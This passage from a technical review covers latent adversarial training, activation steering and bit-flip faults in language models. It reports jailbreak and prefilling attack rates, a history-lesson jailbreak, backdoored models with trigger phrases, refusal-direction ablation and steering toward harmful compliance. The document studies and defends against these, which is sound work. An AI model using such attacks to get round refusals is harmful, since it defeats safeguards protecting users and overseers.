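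| R2D2 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 44.1% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% | 0.84 |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% | 0.84 |
| Refusal + embedding + untargeted LAT | 9.9% | 37.5% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0.84 |
| Refusal + embedding + targeted LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.3% | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement from the original Llama 2 to the fully trained version came before LAT was added, so comparing only those two models overstates LAT's effect. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rate was 18.2 per cent for the original model, 13.0 per cent after refusal training, 2.0 per cent after adding embedding perturbations, and 1.3 per cent after adding LAT. With three seeds, only the difference for GCG is clearly larger than the random variation.

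LAT's benefit appears larger under a second automated grader, from the HarmBench test suite. This grader labelled more answers as harmful, and its average attack success rates were 35.5 per cent after refusal training, 8.5 per cent with embedding perturbations and 4.2 per cent when LAT was added. The last reduction came mainly from two attacks, PAIR, whose success rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 per cent, and GCG, whose rate fell from 8.0 to 1.8 per cent. LAT therefore probably helps, but the size of the measured benefit depends on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and found that in some cases most of those StrongReject counted as successes might be false alarms, which makes differences of about 1 per cent hard to interpret.

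Token embeddings are activations too, so the large gain from perturbing them still supports training on perturbed activations. It gives less support to the idea that the deeper, more abstract layers are the right place to perturb. The comparison did not include refusal training with LAT but no embedding perturbations, which would have helped separate the effect of LAT from that of embedding perturbations. For Llama 3, it also did not include a version with embedding perturbations alone, so we can't tell how much of the model's improvement came from LAT.

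The Llama 3 results show that the search needs the right target. After untargeted LAT, prefilling succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, far more often than after refusal training alone. This fits the concern about incoherent text, because prefilling supplies the beginning of a compliant answer, which an untargeted search doesn't have to produce.

The full defense needed about nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, and so did the version without LAT. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the full defense. Targeted LAT also reduced general ability somewhat. Llama 3's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, and Llama 2's MT-Bench score fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Llama 2 complied with 96.2 per cent of harmless requests, down from 97.6 per cent before training.

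Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a history lesson.

### Backdoors and unlearning

LAT made a bigger difference when the developer knew roughly what the bad behavior was but not what triggered it. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that other researchers had backdoored, each to answer harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret phrase. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and repeated the fine-tuning with targeted LAT at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The training data contained neither the phrases nor the models' own triggered answers.

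A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. When the prompt contained the trigger, the average score was −9.3 for the original models, −6.3 after DPO and 1.9 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone slightly strengthened one of the backdoors. Adding LAT did little harm to general ability, with MMLU scores at most one point lower than with DPO alone in nine of ten comparisons and 2.3 points lower in the other.

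The paper goes too far in suggesting that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. The trigger phrase still affected the LAT-trained models, which scored 3.9 on average without it and about two points lower with it. In one model, the score fell from 3.9 to nearly zero when the phrase was present. The method also relied on knowing that the hidden behavior consisted of harmful answers. A backdoor that made a model write subtly faulty code would require a different target for the search.

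The third application was unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They scored its remaining familiarity with the books from 0 to 1, and LAT lowered the score in all five tests. The largest drop, from 0.116 to 0.039, was in a test that put a summary of the books in the prompt. The model's MMLU score fell from 45.6 to 43.9 per cent.

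In another experiment, they removed potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B. They added LAT to two existing methods. Gradient ascent makes the text to be forgotten less likely, while RMU replaces the activations that such text produces with a random vector. They then tested the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. To see whether the knowledge was really gone, they trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten text and tested it again.

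| Method | Biology | Biology after re-learning | Hacking | Hacking after re-learning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5% | | 43.2% | | 59.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 30.1% | 42.2% | 48.0% |
| Gradient ascent + LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 29.6% | 40.0% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| RMU + LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 58.0% |

LAT improved forgetting in all four comparisons, and with gradient ascent it also preserved much more of the model's general ability. The LAT models still had less of the dangerous knowledge after re-learning, but there is little sign that LAT slowed re-learning. Models gained almost the same number of points from re-learning, 15.7 on average without LAT and 15.9 with it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant, reporting that re-learning closed 74.7 per cent of the gap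 to the original model without LAT but only 59.9 per cent with it. These percentages differ because the LAT models started from lower scores, which made the gap larger.

### Training on random perturbations

Gu and colleagues proposed a simpler defense against their own attack, which adds noise as strong as the activation itself. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, starts with requests that the model refused until a random perturbation was added. It adds new random noise of the same size at the layer where the attack worked and trains the model to give its original safe answer. Despite its name, the method uses random perturbations instead of searching for worst-case ones.

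The training took only 20 steps. To preserve general ability, Gu and colleagues then took a weighted average of the new and original weights. They set the new weights' share as high as possible, up to one half, while keeping accuracy on CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) within five points of the original. The table shows that share, the attack's success rate (averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its nearest neighbours) and two measures of ability, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

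| Model | Share of new weights | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.2 | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.2 | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
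| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The attack became less successful on every model, by between 7 and 35 points. The improvement was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept only a tenth of the change in its weights, and largest for one of the two models that kept half. This suggests that the accuracy limit determined much of the result. The limit also guaranteed stable performance on CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K five of the six models lost between one and five points, although Gu and colleagues describe general performance as stable.

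The models also gave fewer harmful answers without perturbation. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 62.8 to 15.7 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 37.1 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It's hard to attribute these drops to the noise, because the models also received extra training on safe answers. Training control models on the same answers without noise would have separated the two effects.

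The test's main weakness is that it used the same type of random noise as the training. The gradient version of the attack was about twice as successful as random noise at the worst layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a model that withstands random noise may still fail when someone chooses the direction of the perturbation. Casper and colleagues included random perturbations as a control for this reason. In their image experiment, LAT gave better trade-offs than random perturbations of the same length, but the difference was less consistent in their text classifier.

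### Changes to the refusal direction

If LAT makes refusals more robust, it should change how the model represents them. In many language models, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along one direction, and removing that direction suppresses refusals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how LAT affects this direction by comparing three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

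They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the average activations at layer 14. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the refusal direction u. Their attack then replaces every activation x, at all layers and token positions, with

x − (u·x)u

which removes the part of x that lies along u. In the toy network, removing the direction (1, −1) from h = (3, 1) leaves (2, 2), a tie. The change has a length of 1.41, so in this case the attack moves exactly as far as the decision boundary. In a language model the length of the change depends on the activation, and nothing keeps it within the limit r that LAT used.

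Abbas and colleagues also broke down the differences between harmful and harmless activations into perpendicular components. The two largest components accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance after LAT, compared with 54 per cent for the original model and 49 per cent after embedding-space training. LAT concentrated the representation of refusal in fewer directions, though they had expected LAT to spread it over more.

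They then tested each model on 520 harmful requests, using refusal directions from different models:

| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The numbers are the percentages of requests the model still refused, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The LAT model refused less often than the other two when attacked with its own direction. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to such attacks. The comparison with embedding-space training supports this, but the LAT model's refusal rate was only 3.5 points below the original model's, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

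The LAT model's direction worked best on all three models. On the original model, it left a refusal rate about half as high as the model's own direction did. Training a model with LAT can therefore give an attacker a better tool against related models, if the attacker can read the LAT model's activations.

The study covers only one model and untargeted LAT. It is not known whether targeted LAT, which perturbs four layers, has the same side effect.

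### LAT as a baseline in 2026

Researchers use LAT as a baseline for newer defenses. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, CC-Delta, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. A sparse autoencoder translates an activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. CC-Delta finds the features that change when a jailbreak template surrounds a harmful request, and adds a fixed vector at run time to reverse the change, without altering the model's weights.

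Assogba and colleagues tested four models with between two and nine billion parameters against 12 types of jailbreak. LAT made three of the models safer than CC-Delta did at any setting. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT reduced general ability more, as measured by knowledge, instruction following and fluency. CC-Delta also lets the developer adjust the balance between safety and usefulness after training, whereas LAT produces a model with a fixed balance.

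LAT and CC-Delta used different training data, which complicates the comparison. LAT used about twice as much, but CC-Delta's examples included five of the 12 jailbreak types in the test. Assogba and colleagues followed the original LAT recipe, which uses plain harmful requests. CC-Delta's advantage makes LAT's lead on three models more impressive. Circuit breakers, another method that retrains the model, reduced fluency almost to zero on three of the four models, so LAT clearly did better than circuit breakers in this test.

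LAT therefore remained a strong baseline in 2026, at least for models of this size, though it made some of them considerably less capable. Researchers are also trying to make this kind of training more efficient, as in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. However, these comparisons rank defenses by how well they resist text attacks, and the ranking could change if the attacker perturbed the model's activations instead.

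### Why LAT gives no guarantee

The maximum in the training objective is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. LAT can't compute it, and uses the loss at the perturbation that the search happened to find:

loss found by the search ≤ worst loss ≤ provable upper bound

Certified training lowers the upper bound on the worst loss, so a small enough bound proves that no permitted perturbation succeeds. LAT lowers the loss at the perturbation its search finds, which can be small even when the worst loss is large. In the toy network with r = 1, a poor search that only lowers the first score finds d = (−1, 0), where the loss is 0.31, although the worst loss is 0.44.

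In a deep network the gap can be much larger, and training can widen it. Suppose the margin stays at 2 for every perturbation up to length 0.5, but drops below zero at length 0.6 in one direction. The gradient is zero at h, so a search that starts there doesn't move, and its result wrongly suggests that the model is safe. Weight updates that flatten the loss around h would seem to improve robustness even if they left the harmful perturbation in place. Restarting the search from random points would help only if one of them landed near the harmful direction.

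Training loss is also an average over the training examples, so it can be low even if the model fails on a few of them. A low loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new prompts either, since their activations may lie closer to a harmful region.

Even a perfect search would cover only the perturbations it was allowed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models on bounded changes to activations at the prompt's token positions, whereas Gu and colleagues' attack changes the activations of generated tokens. Another attack, removing the refusal direction, changes activations at every layer by an amount that depends on the activation. Both attacks fall outside the set of perturbations used in training, so the training objective gives no reason to expect the models to resist them.

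A proof that a model is robust to perturbations at one layer, across all token positions, would also cover small enough perturbations at an earlier layer. But under the known Lipschitz bounds for ordinary transformers, it would cover only tiny perturbations at the earlier layer, and latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't prove robustness at any layer.

An empirical test of latent robustness would compare each model's attack radius before and after LAT. The search for attacks should be stronger than the one used in training and should include layers that training did not perturb. Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. instead evaluated their models on adversarial inputs, backdoor triggers and re-learning. These tests suit their aim of preventing bad behavior in ordinary use, but they don't measure how much larger an activation perturbation the models can withstand after LAT.

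## Activation steering and its side effects

Developers add steering vectors to change a model's behavior, whereas in latent adversarial training a perturbation that changes the model's behavior counts as a failure.

### Making and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one behavior, such as the same question with a flattering answer and with an honest one. The developer runs the model on all of them, records the activation at one layer, and subtracts the two averages:

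v = average h over the positive examples − average h over the negative examples

For each token the model generates, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

The subtraction should cancel what the two sets share, such as topic and wording, but it does so imperfectly. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue that plain averages also pick up unrelated concepts and are dominated by a few tokens. Their method therefore gives more weight to the examples that express the concept best.

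The best layer to steer depends on the model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Three responded best around the middle layers, and Qwen2.5 responded best about two thirds of the way through. Raj also reports the length of αv relative to the typical activation at that layer, because α alone isn't comparable across models.

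### A guarantee in two parts

Let T(h) be a score for the target behavior, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be scores for everything the developer wants to protect. For every activation h from a stated set of inputs, the guarantee is:

T(h + αv) − T(h) ≥ γ

|Sᵢ(h + αv) − Sᵢ(h)| ≤ ε for every i

The developer chooses the gain γ and the tolerance ε. The perturbation set contains only the vector αv, whereas a defense has to cover a whole ball of vectors. The hard part is listing the protected scores, which should include every behavior that matters.

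If no latent perturbation could change a model's output, steering would have neither side effects nor its intended effect. The model would also be useless, because any two activations differ by some vector d, so the rest of the network, g, would have to return the same output for every prompt. The conflict is milder when the perturbation set is limited. If a refusal has a certified radius r, a steering vector has to be longer than r to remove it. A small Lipschitz constant also limits both the side effects and the intended effect.

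### How far the linear prediction holds

For a small strength, the effect on T is roughly α times the slope of T along v. Write s = ∇T·v for this slope. The slope itself changes as the activation moves, and the second derivative along v, vᵀHv, measures how fast. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of T. If this curvature stays between −K and K all the way from h to h + αv, Taylor's theorem gives

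T(h + αv) − T(h) ≥ αs − ½Kα²

Steering is guaranteed to work in the intended direction for α below 2s/K. The linear prediction is accurate to within 10 per cent for α up to 0.2s/K.

A side effect is bounded in the same way, by α|∇S·v| + ½K′α², where K′ limits the curvature of S. If v is perpendicular to the gradient of S, only the squared term remains. The intended effect then grows in proportion to α and the side effect at most in proportion to α², which favors steering with a small α.

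For example, take the activation h = (3, 1) again, and let the target score be T = h₁ − 10(h₂ − 1)². Suppose the positive examples have an average activation of (3.49, 1.10) and the negative ones (2.51, 0.90). The steering vector is then v = (0.98, 0.20), and

T(h + αv) − T(h) = 0.98α − 0.4α²

At α = 1, the linear prediction for the gain is 0.98, but the actual gain is 0.58. The gain peaks at 0.60 when α is about 1.2. Beyond α = 2.45, steering reverses the behavior, and at α = 3 the change is −0.66.

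We can now add a protected score S = 3h₂ with a tolerance of 0.3. Steering changes S by 0.6α, so α can be at most 0.5, which gives a target gain of 0.39. A developer who needs a gain of 0.5 can't get it without exceeding the tolerance.

The second entry of v makes up only 4 per cent of the squared length, but it causes both the nonlinearity in the gain and the change in S. With (0.98, 0) instead, the gain is 0.98α at any strength and S doesn't change. The example also shows how loose a proven bound can be. The sharpest curvature in any direction is 20, and a proof that used only this number to describe the curvature would guarantee the right sign only up to α = 0.098, one twenty-fifth of the true limit.

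In a language model, this analysis applies to the next-token probabilities for a fixed text. Once steering changes a token, the later activations come from a different text, and the derivatives computed on the original text no longer describe them.

The steering strengths that work in practice may also be far too large for a robustness guarantee to cover. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads, which made models carry out a task such as translating a word into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change in activation that the task itself normally causes. Vectors as long as that normal change did very little. The researchers chose these two settings for their strong steering effect, so the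 ratios may not be typical.

### Removing the sharp part of a vector

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, from October 2026, applies the curvature argument to real models. Its loss is the negative log probability of one token that signals the desired behavior, which for refusals is the "I" of "I can't help with that". The Hessian of the average loss with respect to the steering vector has more than 12 million entries, so the paper estimates only its most extreme directions, using differences between gradients on 12 prompts.

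The experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks: making the model more positive, more willing to correct misconceptions, more respectful when provoked, and more likely to refuse harmful requests. With three layers per model and task, there are 36 conditions. In each, the study steers with only the part of the steering vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions, after rescaling it.

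Steering reversed the intended behavior on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition. But the measure counts an input as reversed whenever the unwanted token ends up more likely than the wanted one. It doesn't subtract the difference before steering, so an input where the model already preferred the unwanted token counts as reversed even if steering did nothing. Random directions scored 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, so a rate of 53 or 60 per cent is no evidence of reversal, though the 100 per cent rates for Llama on refusals still stand out.

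Removing the sharp part of the steering vector, which holds only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length, improved steering in all 25 tests on generated text. On one layer of Mistral, it raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.67 to 0.97. Qwen refused 78 per cent of harmful requests without steering. The ordinary vector, which was meant to increase refusals, lowered that rate to between 36 and 44 per cent, while the vector without its sharp part raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent.

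The paper describes the ordinary vectors in such cases as inverted, meaning that they point the wrong way, but its own control suggests otherwise. At layer 10 of Qwen, the vector reduced refusals from 78 to 44 per cent, but its negative also reduced them, to 68 per cent. At layer 14 of Llama, refusals fell from 62 to 24 per cent with the vector and to 38 per cent with its negative. If the vectors merely pointed the wrong way, negating them would have raised refusals. Qwen's two drops, of 34 and 10 points, average 22 points, which is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. A curvature term would behave this way, since α² is the same for α and −α. These tests used a strength of 5, so higher-order terms probably matter too.

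Cleaning the vector reduced its side effects but did not remove them. Given 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux, Qwen refused 4 per cent without steering, 16 per cent with the ordinary vector and 11 per cent with the cleaned one.

Besides these measurements, the paper proves that the cleaned vector's curvature can't exceed that of the 16th-sharpest direction, and gives the reduction as a median factor of 4. This factor is the ratio of the sharpest direction's curvature to the 16th's, so it would apply only to a vector that lay entirely along the sharpest direction. For a vector with 5 per cent of its squared length in the sharp directions, a ratio of 4 lowers the upper limit on curvature by only about 13 per cent. The actual curvature may drop much more, as it does in the two-number example, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will. The theorem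 also concerns a single token's loss at strength 1, while the tests on generated text used strengths of 3 and 5.

### Minimizing collateral change

The curvature study tries to make the target effect more reliable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, work on the second half of the guarantee. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the steered activation x must align with the target direction, keeps its length unchanged, and looks for the x that minimizes

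(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. It makes the penalty for a change larger in directions where the model's activations are usually large, on the assumption that those directions carry features the model needs. If all directions are penalized equally, the best solution is to rotate h straight towards the target, a method called Slerp.

Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the search, run in infinitely small steps from the Slerp solution, always reaches the minimum, but there are exceptions. For example, let h = (0.6, 0, 0.8), let the target direction be (0, 0, 1) with a required alignment of 0, and let Σ be diagonal with entries 1, 0.1 and 1. The search starts at (1, 0, 0), where the objective is 0.80. It never moves, because the gradient along the permitted circle is zero there, although the objective is lower at (0.6, 0.8, 0), at 0.70. The paper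 also describes a slower solver that avoids this problem by comparing all the candidate solutions.

Even an exact minimum would not guarantee small side effects, because the smallest possible cost can still be large and the cost measures changes in the activation, whereas the developer cares about the output. To connect the two, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths and found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as the cost rose (correlations stronger than −0.9). However, stronger steering both raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so a plain distance might have correlated about as well.

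They tested the method by steering models to comply with harmful requests. At equal success, COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy than plain vector addition. Compared with Slerp, it made little difference (averages over all strengths):

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
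| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Slerp also preserves the activation's length but uses no cost matrix. Most of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation instead of lengthening it, and little from the optimization the theorem is about.

### How large the side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on many more behaviors. They steered two Gemma models and one Qwen model towards about 50 behaviors each, and had another model score every answer on 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions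 changed the scores by about 0.007.

About 64 per cent of this variation lies along a single axis from terse to elaborate answers, so steering with a vector for initiative, for example, also makes explanations longer.

Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that this angle explains at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is being steered, while the angle is the same either way. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

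Even at very small strengths, adding the steering vector for behavior A can change behavior B by a different amount than adding the vector for B changes A. The first effect depends on the gradient of B's score, and the second depends on the gradient of A's. The two effects would have to match if each vector were the gradient of its own behavior's score, but a vector computed as a difference between average activations generally isn't that gradient.

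Raj turned the two-part requirement into a selection rule. For each combination of four models, seven behaviors and two directions, he considered only the steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three benchmarks within a limit, taking the pessimistic end of a confidence interval as the estimate. From these he picked the strength with the largest effect. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them.

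With a budget of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 met both requirements on the new data. With three points, 40 of 55 combinations met both, and with five points, 43 of 56 did. Steering almost always had the intended effect, so the failures under the one-point budget came mainly from the benchmarks. Some of these failures may be due to statistical uncertainty. Even if steering changed 5 per cent of the answers on the 1,172 new science questions, equally often for better and for worse, the pessimistic estimate would typically show a loss of more than one point.

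The budget did not protect abilities outside it. At the three-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The intended effect also didn't always carry over to free text. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Raj says that passing the benchmarks does not guarantee that untested abilities are preserved.

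### Predicting whether steering will work

Predicting whether a steering vector will work is useful even if nobody can prove that it will. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) predicts steerability from the activations used to build the vector. It defines steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer against steering strength. The best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector v divided by the total variance within the two sets of examples. Across 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability in each of six models.

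The vector's length may explain part of this, since a longer vector moves the activation further at the same strength and also raises the ratio. But length can't explain all of it, because the average alignment between v and the individual pairs, which doesn't depend on v's length, also correlated at 0.63 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well v recovered that direction. The study used multiple-choice questions and did not test side effects.

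Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, use the first few generated tokens to predict the outcome of steering on a particular prompt. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models and 150 concepts. An answer succeeds if it expresses the concept and still answers the prompt coherently. As steering strength rises, successes first become more common and then rarer, because the answers become incoherent. Across all strengths, only 11 to 23 per cent of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

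Their predictor compares steered and unsteered activations at up to six tokens and classifies the attempt as too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts it had not seen, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It correctly classified 87 to 93 per cent of the attempts that were too strong, but often misclassified successes as too weak. A search that used the predictor to choose which strengths to try found about 98 per cent of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating only 11 per cent as many tokens.

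Side effects are harder to forecast. Ong and colleagues use only unsteered text to estimate how a vector will spread to later layers, then predict its effect on each behavior from that estimate. For the side effects they flagged as major, they predicted the direction correctly in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. This is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace testing.

### The missing bound on side effects

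As of December 2026, no published bound appears to usefully limit the off-target effects of steering a full language model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) concludes that steering alone doesn't guarantee robustness or safety, and recommends combining it with verification and monitoring.

The closest result is from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), whose *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* proves two theorems about the next token. The first gives a lower bound on the intended behavior that rises roughly in proportion to steering strength, then levels off. It assumes that steering shifts the final activation in a direction that separates good answers from bad ones by a fixed margin.

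The second theorem is about helpfulness, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. It assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens, and gives an upper bound on helpfulness that falls with the square of the steering strength. A developer would need a lower bound, because an upper bound is compatible with a complete collapse at any strength. Wolf and colleagues infer from the theorem that weak steering does little harm, but this doesn't follow. Their evidence for it is experimental. On Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 changed the target behavior considerably and reduced accuracy only moderately.

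The upper bound is also loose. With constants in the ranges the paper estimates (0.5 for both the tightness and the rate of decay, and 90 per cent of the probability on the most likely tokens), the bound at a strength of 2.5 is 0.83 for a question that the unsteered model answers correctly with probability 0.80. Because the bound is higher than the original probability, it doesn't prove that steering does any harm, nor does it limit how much harm steering could do.

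## Hardware faults in activations

A soft error usually changes one random number in an activation, by an amount that depends on which bit flips, whereas a steering vector changes many numbers by chosen amounts. Particle strikes, voltage fluctuations and heat can cause soft errors. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that smaller transistors and lower voltages have made graphics processors (GPUs) more susceptible to them, especially in satellites.

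### How a flipped bit changes an activation

Many models store activations in float16, a format with 16 bits per number. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E, and ten hold a fraction F between 0 and 1. For most values, the number is

± (1 + F) · 2^(E − 15)

For 0.5, the exponent E is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value from 0.5 to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The latent perturbation d is then a vector with 32,767.5 in one entry and zeros everywhere else. None of the other 15 possible flips changes 0.5 by more than 1.

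The effect of flipping the top exponent bit depends on the original number. The flip turns 1 into infinity and any number between 1 and 2 into NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every result computed from it. If the number is 2 or more, the top bit is already set, so the flip makes the number tiny. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In the toy network with h = (3, 1), three of the 32 possible single-bit flips in float16 change the winner. They turn 3 into −3, 3 into about 0.00003, or 1 into infinity. Another flip turns 3 into 768, a perturbation more than 500 times as long as the exact radius of 1.41, but the first class still wins. No certificate for a ball could cover this flip, because a ball that large also contains shorter perturbations that change the winner.

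A more suitable perturbation set is the list of possible bit flips. An activation of 768 numbers has 12,288 possible flips at one layer and token position. Running the remainder g on each would show exactly which flips change the output for that input. Doing this for all 12 blocks of GPT-2 small and a 100-token prompt would take almost 15 million runs, and the result would hold only for that prompt.

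A fault in a stored weight also perturbs activations. If a weight changes from w to w′, the sum it contributes to changes by (w′ − w) times the activation it multiplies. This happens at every token position the layer processes until someone reloads the weights. A bit flip in an activation happens once, although its effects may still reach later tokens through the model's cache.

### One flipped bit in a language model

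Huang and colleagues measured the damage on 13 tasks with three main models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B Chat and Gemma 7B. In each trial they flipped one bit in an activation or a weight. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any change in the answer came from the fault. The table shows average accuracy over the three models on science questions (ARC), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The columns separate faults that occurred while the model was reading the prompt, producing its first token or producing a later one.

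| Task | No fault | Activation: prompt | Activation: first token | Activation: later | Weight: prompt | Weight: first token | Weight: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3% | 75.7% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 74.9% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 41.9% |

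The largest average losses were 4.25 percentage points on a multiple-choice task (BoolQ) and 5.01 points on a task that required written answers (HumanEval). Individual models sometimes lost slightly more. For example, Gemma lost 5.3 points on HumanEval.

Activation faults did the most damage at the first generated token. On multiple-choice tasks, this is partly because the first token is the answer that gets scored, and later faults can't change it. A fault in the prompt also affects only one of many positions, while the first token depends directly on the activation at the last position. In longer answers, faults at a few later tokens also matter a great deal. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent at most of these steps but fell by up to 10 per cent at two of them.

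The average losses are small, but a few flips are very harmful. When Huang and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit while Phi was reading BoolQ prompts, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 62.8 per cent. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, which would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points, the same as the measured loss for random flips. This one bit could therefore account for the whole loss, but the estimate is rough because accuracy for the other bits ranged from 80.5 to 92.9 per cent, sometimes above the fault-free accuracy.

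The number format matters for the same reason. Recovery from bit flips was best with quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Huang and colleagues attribute bfloat16's weakness to its large exponent field, but float32 also has eight exponent bits. Bfloat16 probably recovers worse than float32 because it is shorter, so a random flip hits its top exponent bit one time in 16 instead of one time in 32.

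### Where faults do the most damage

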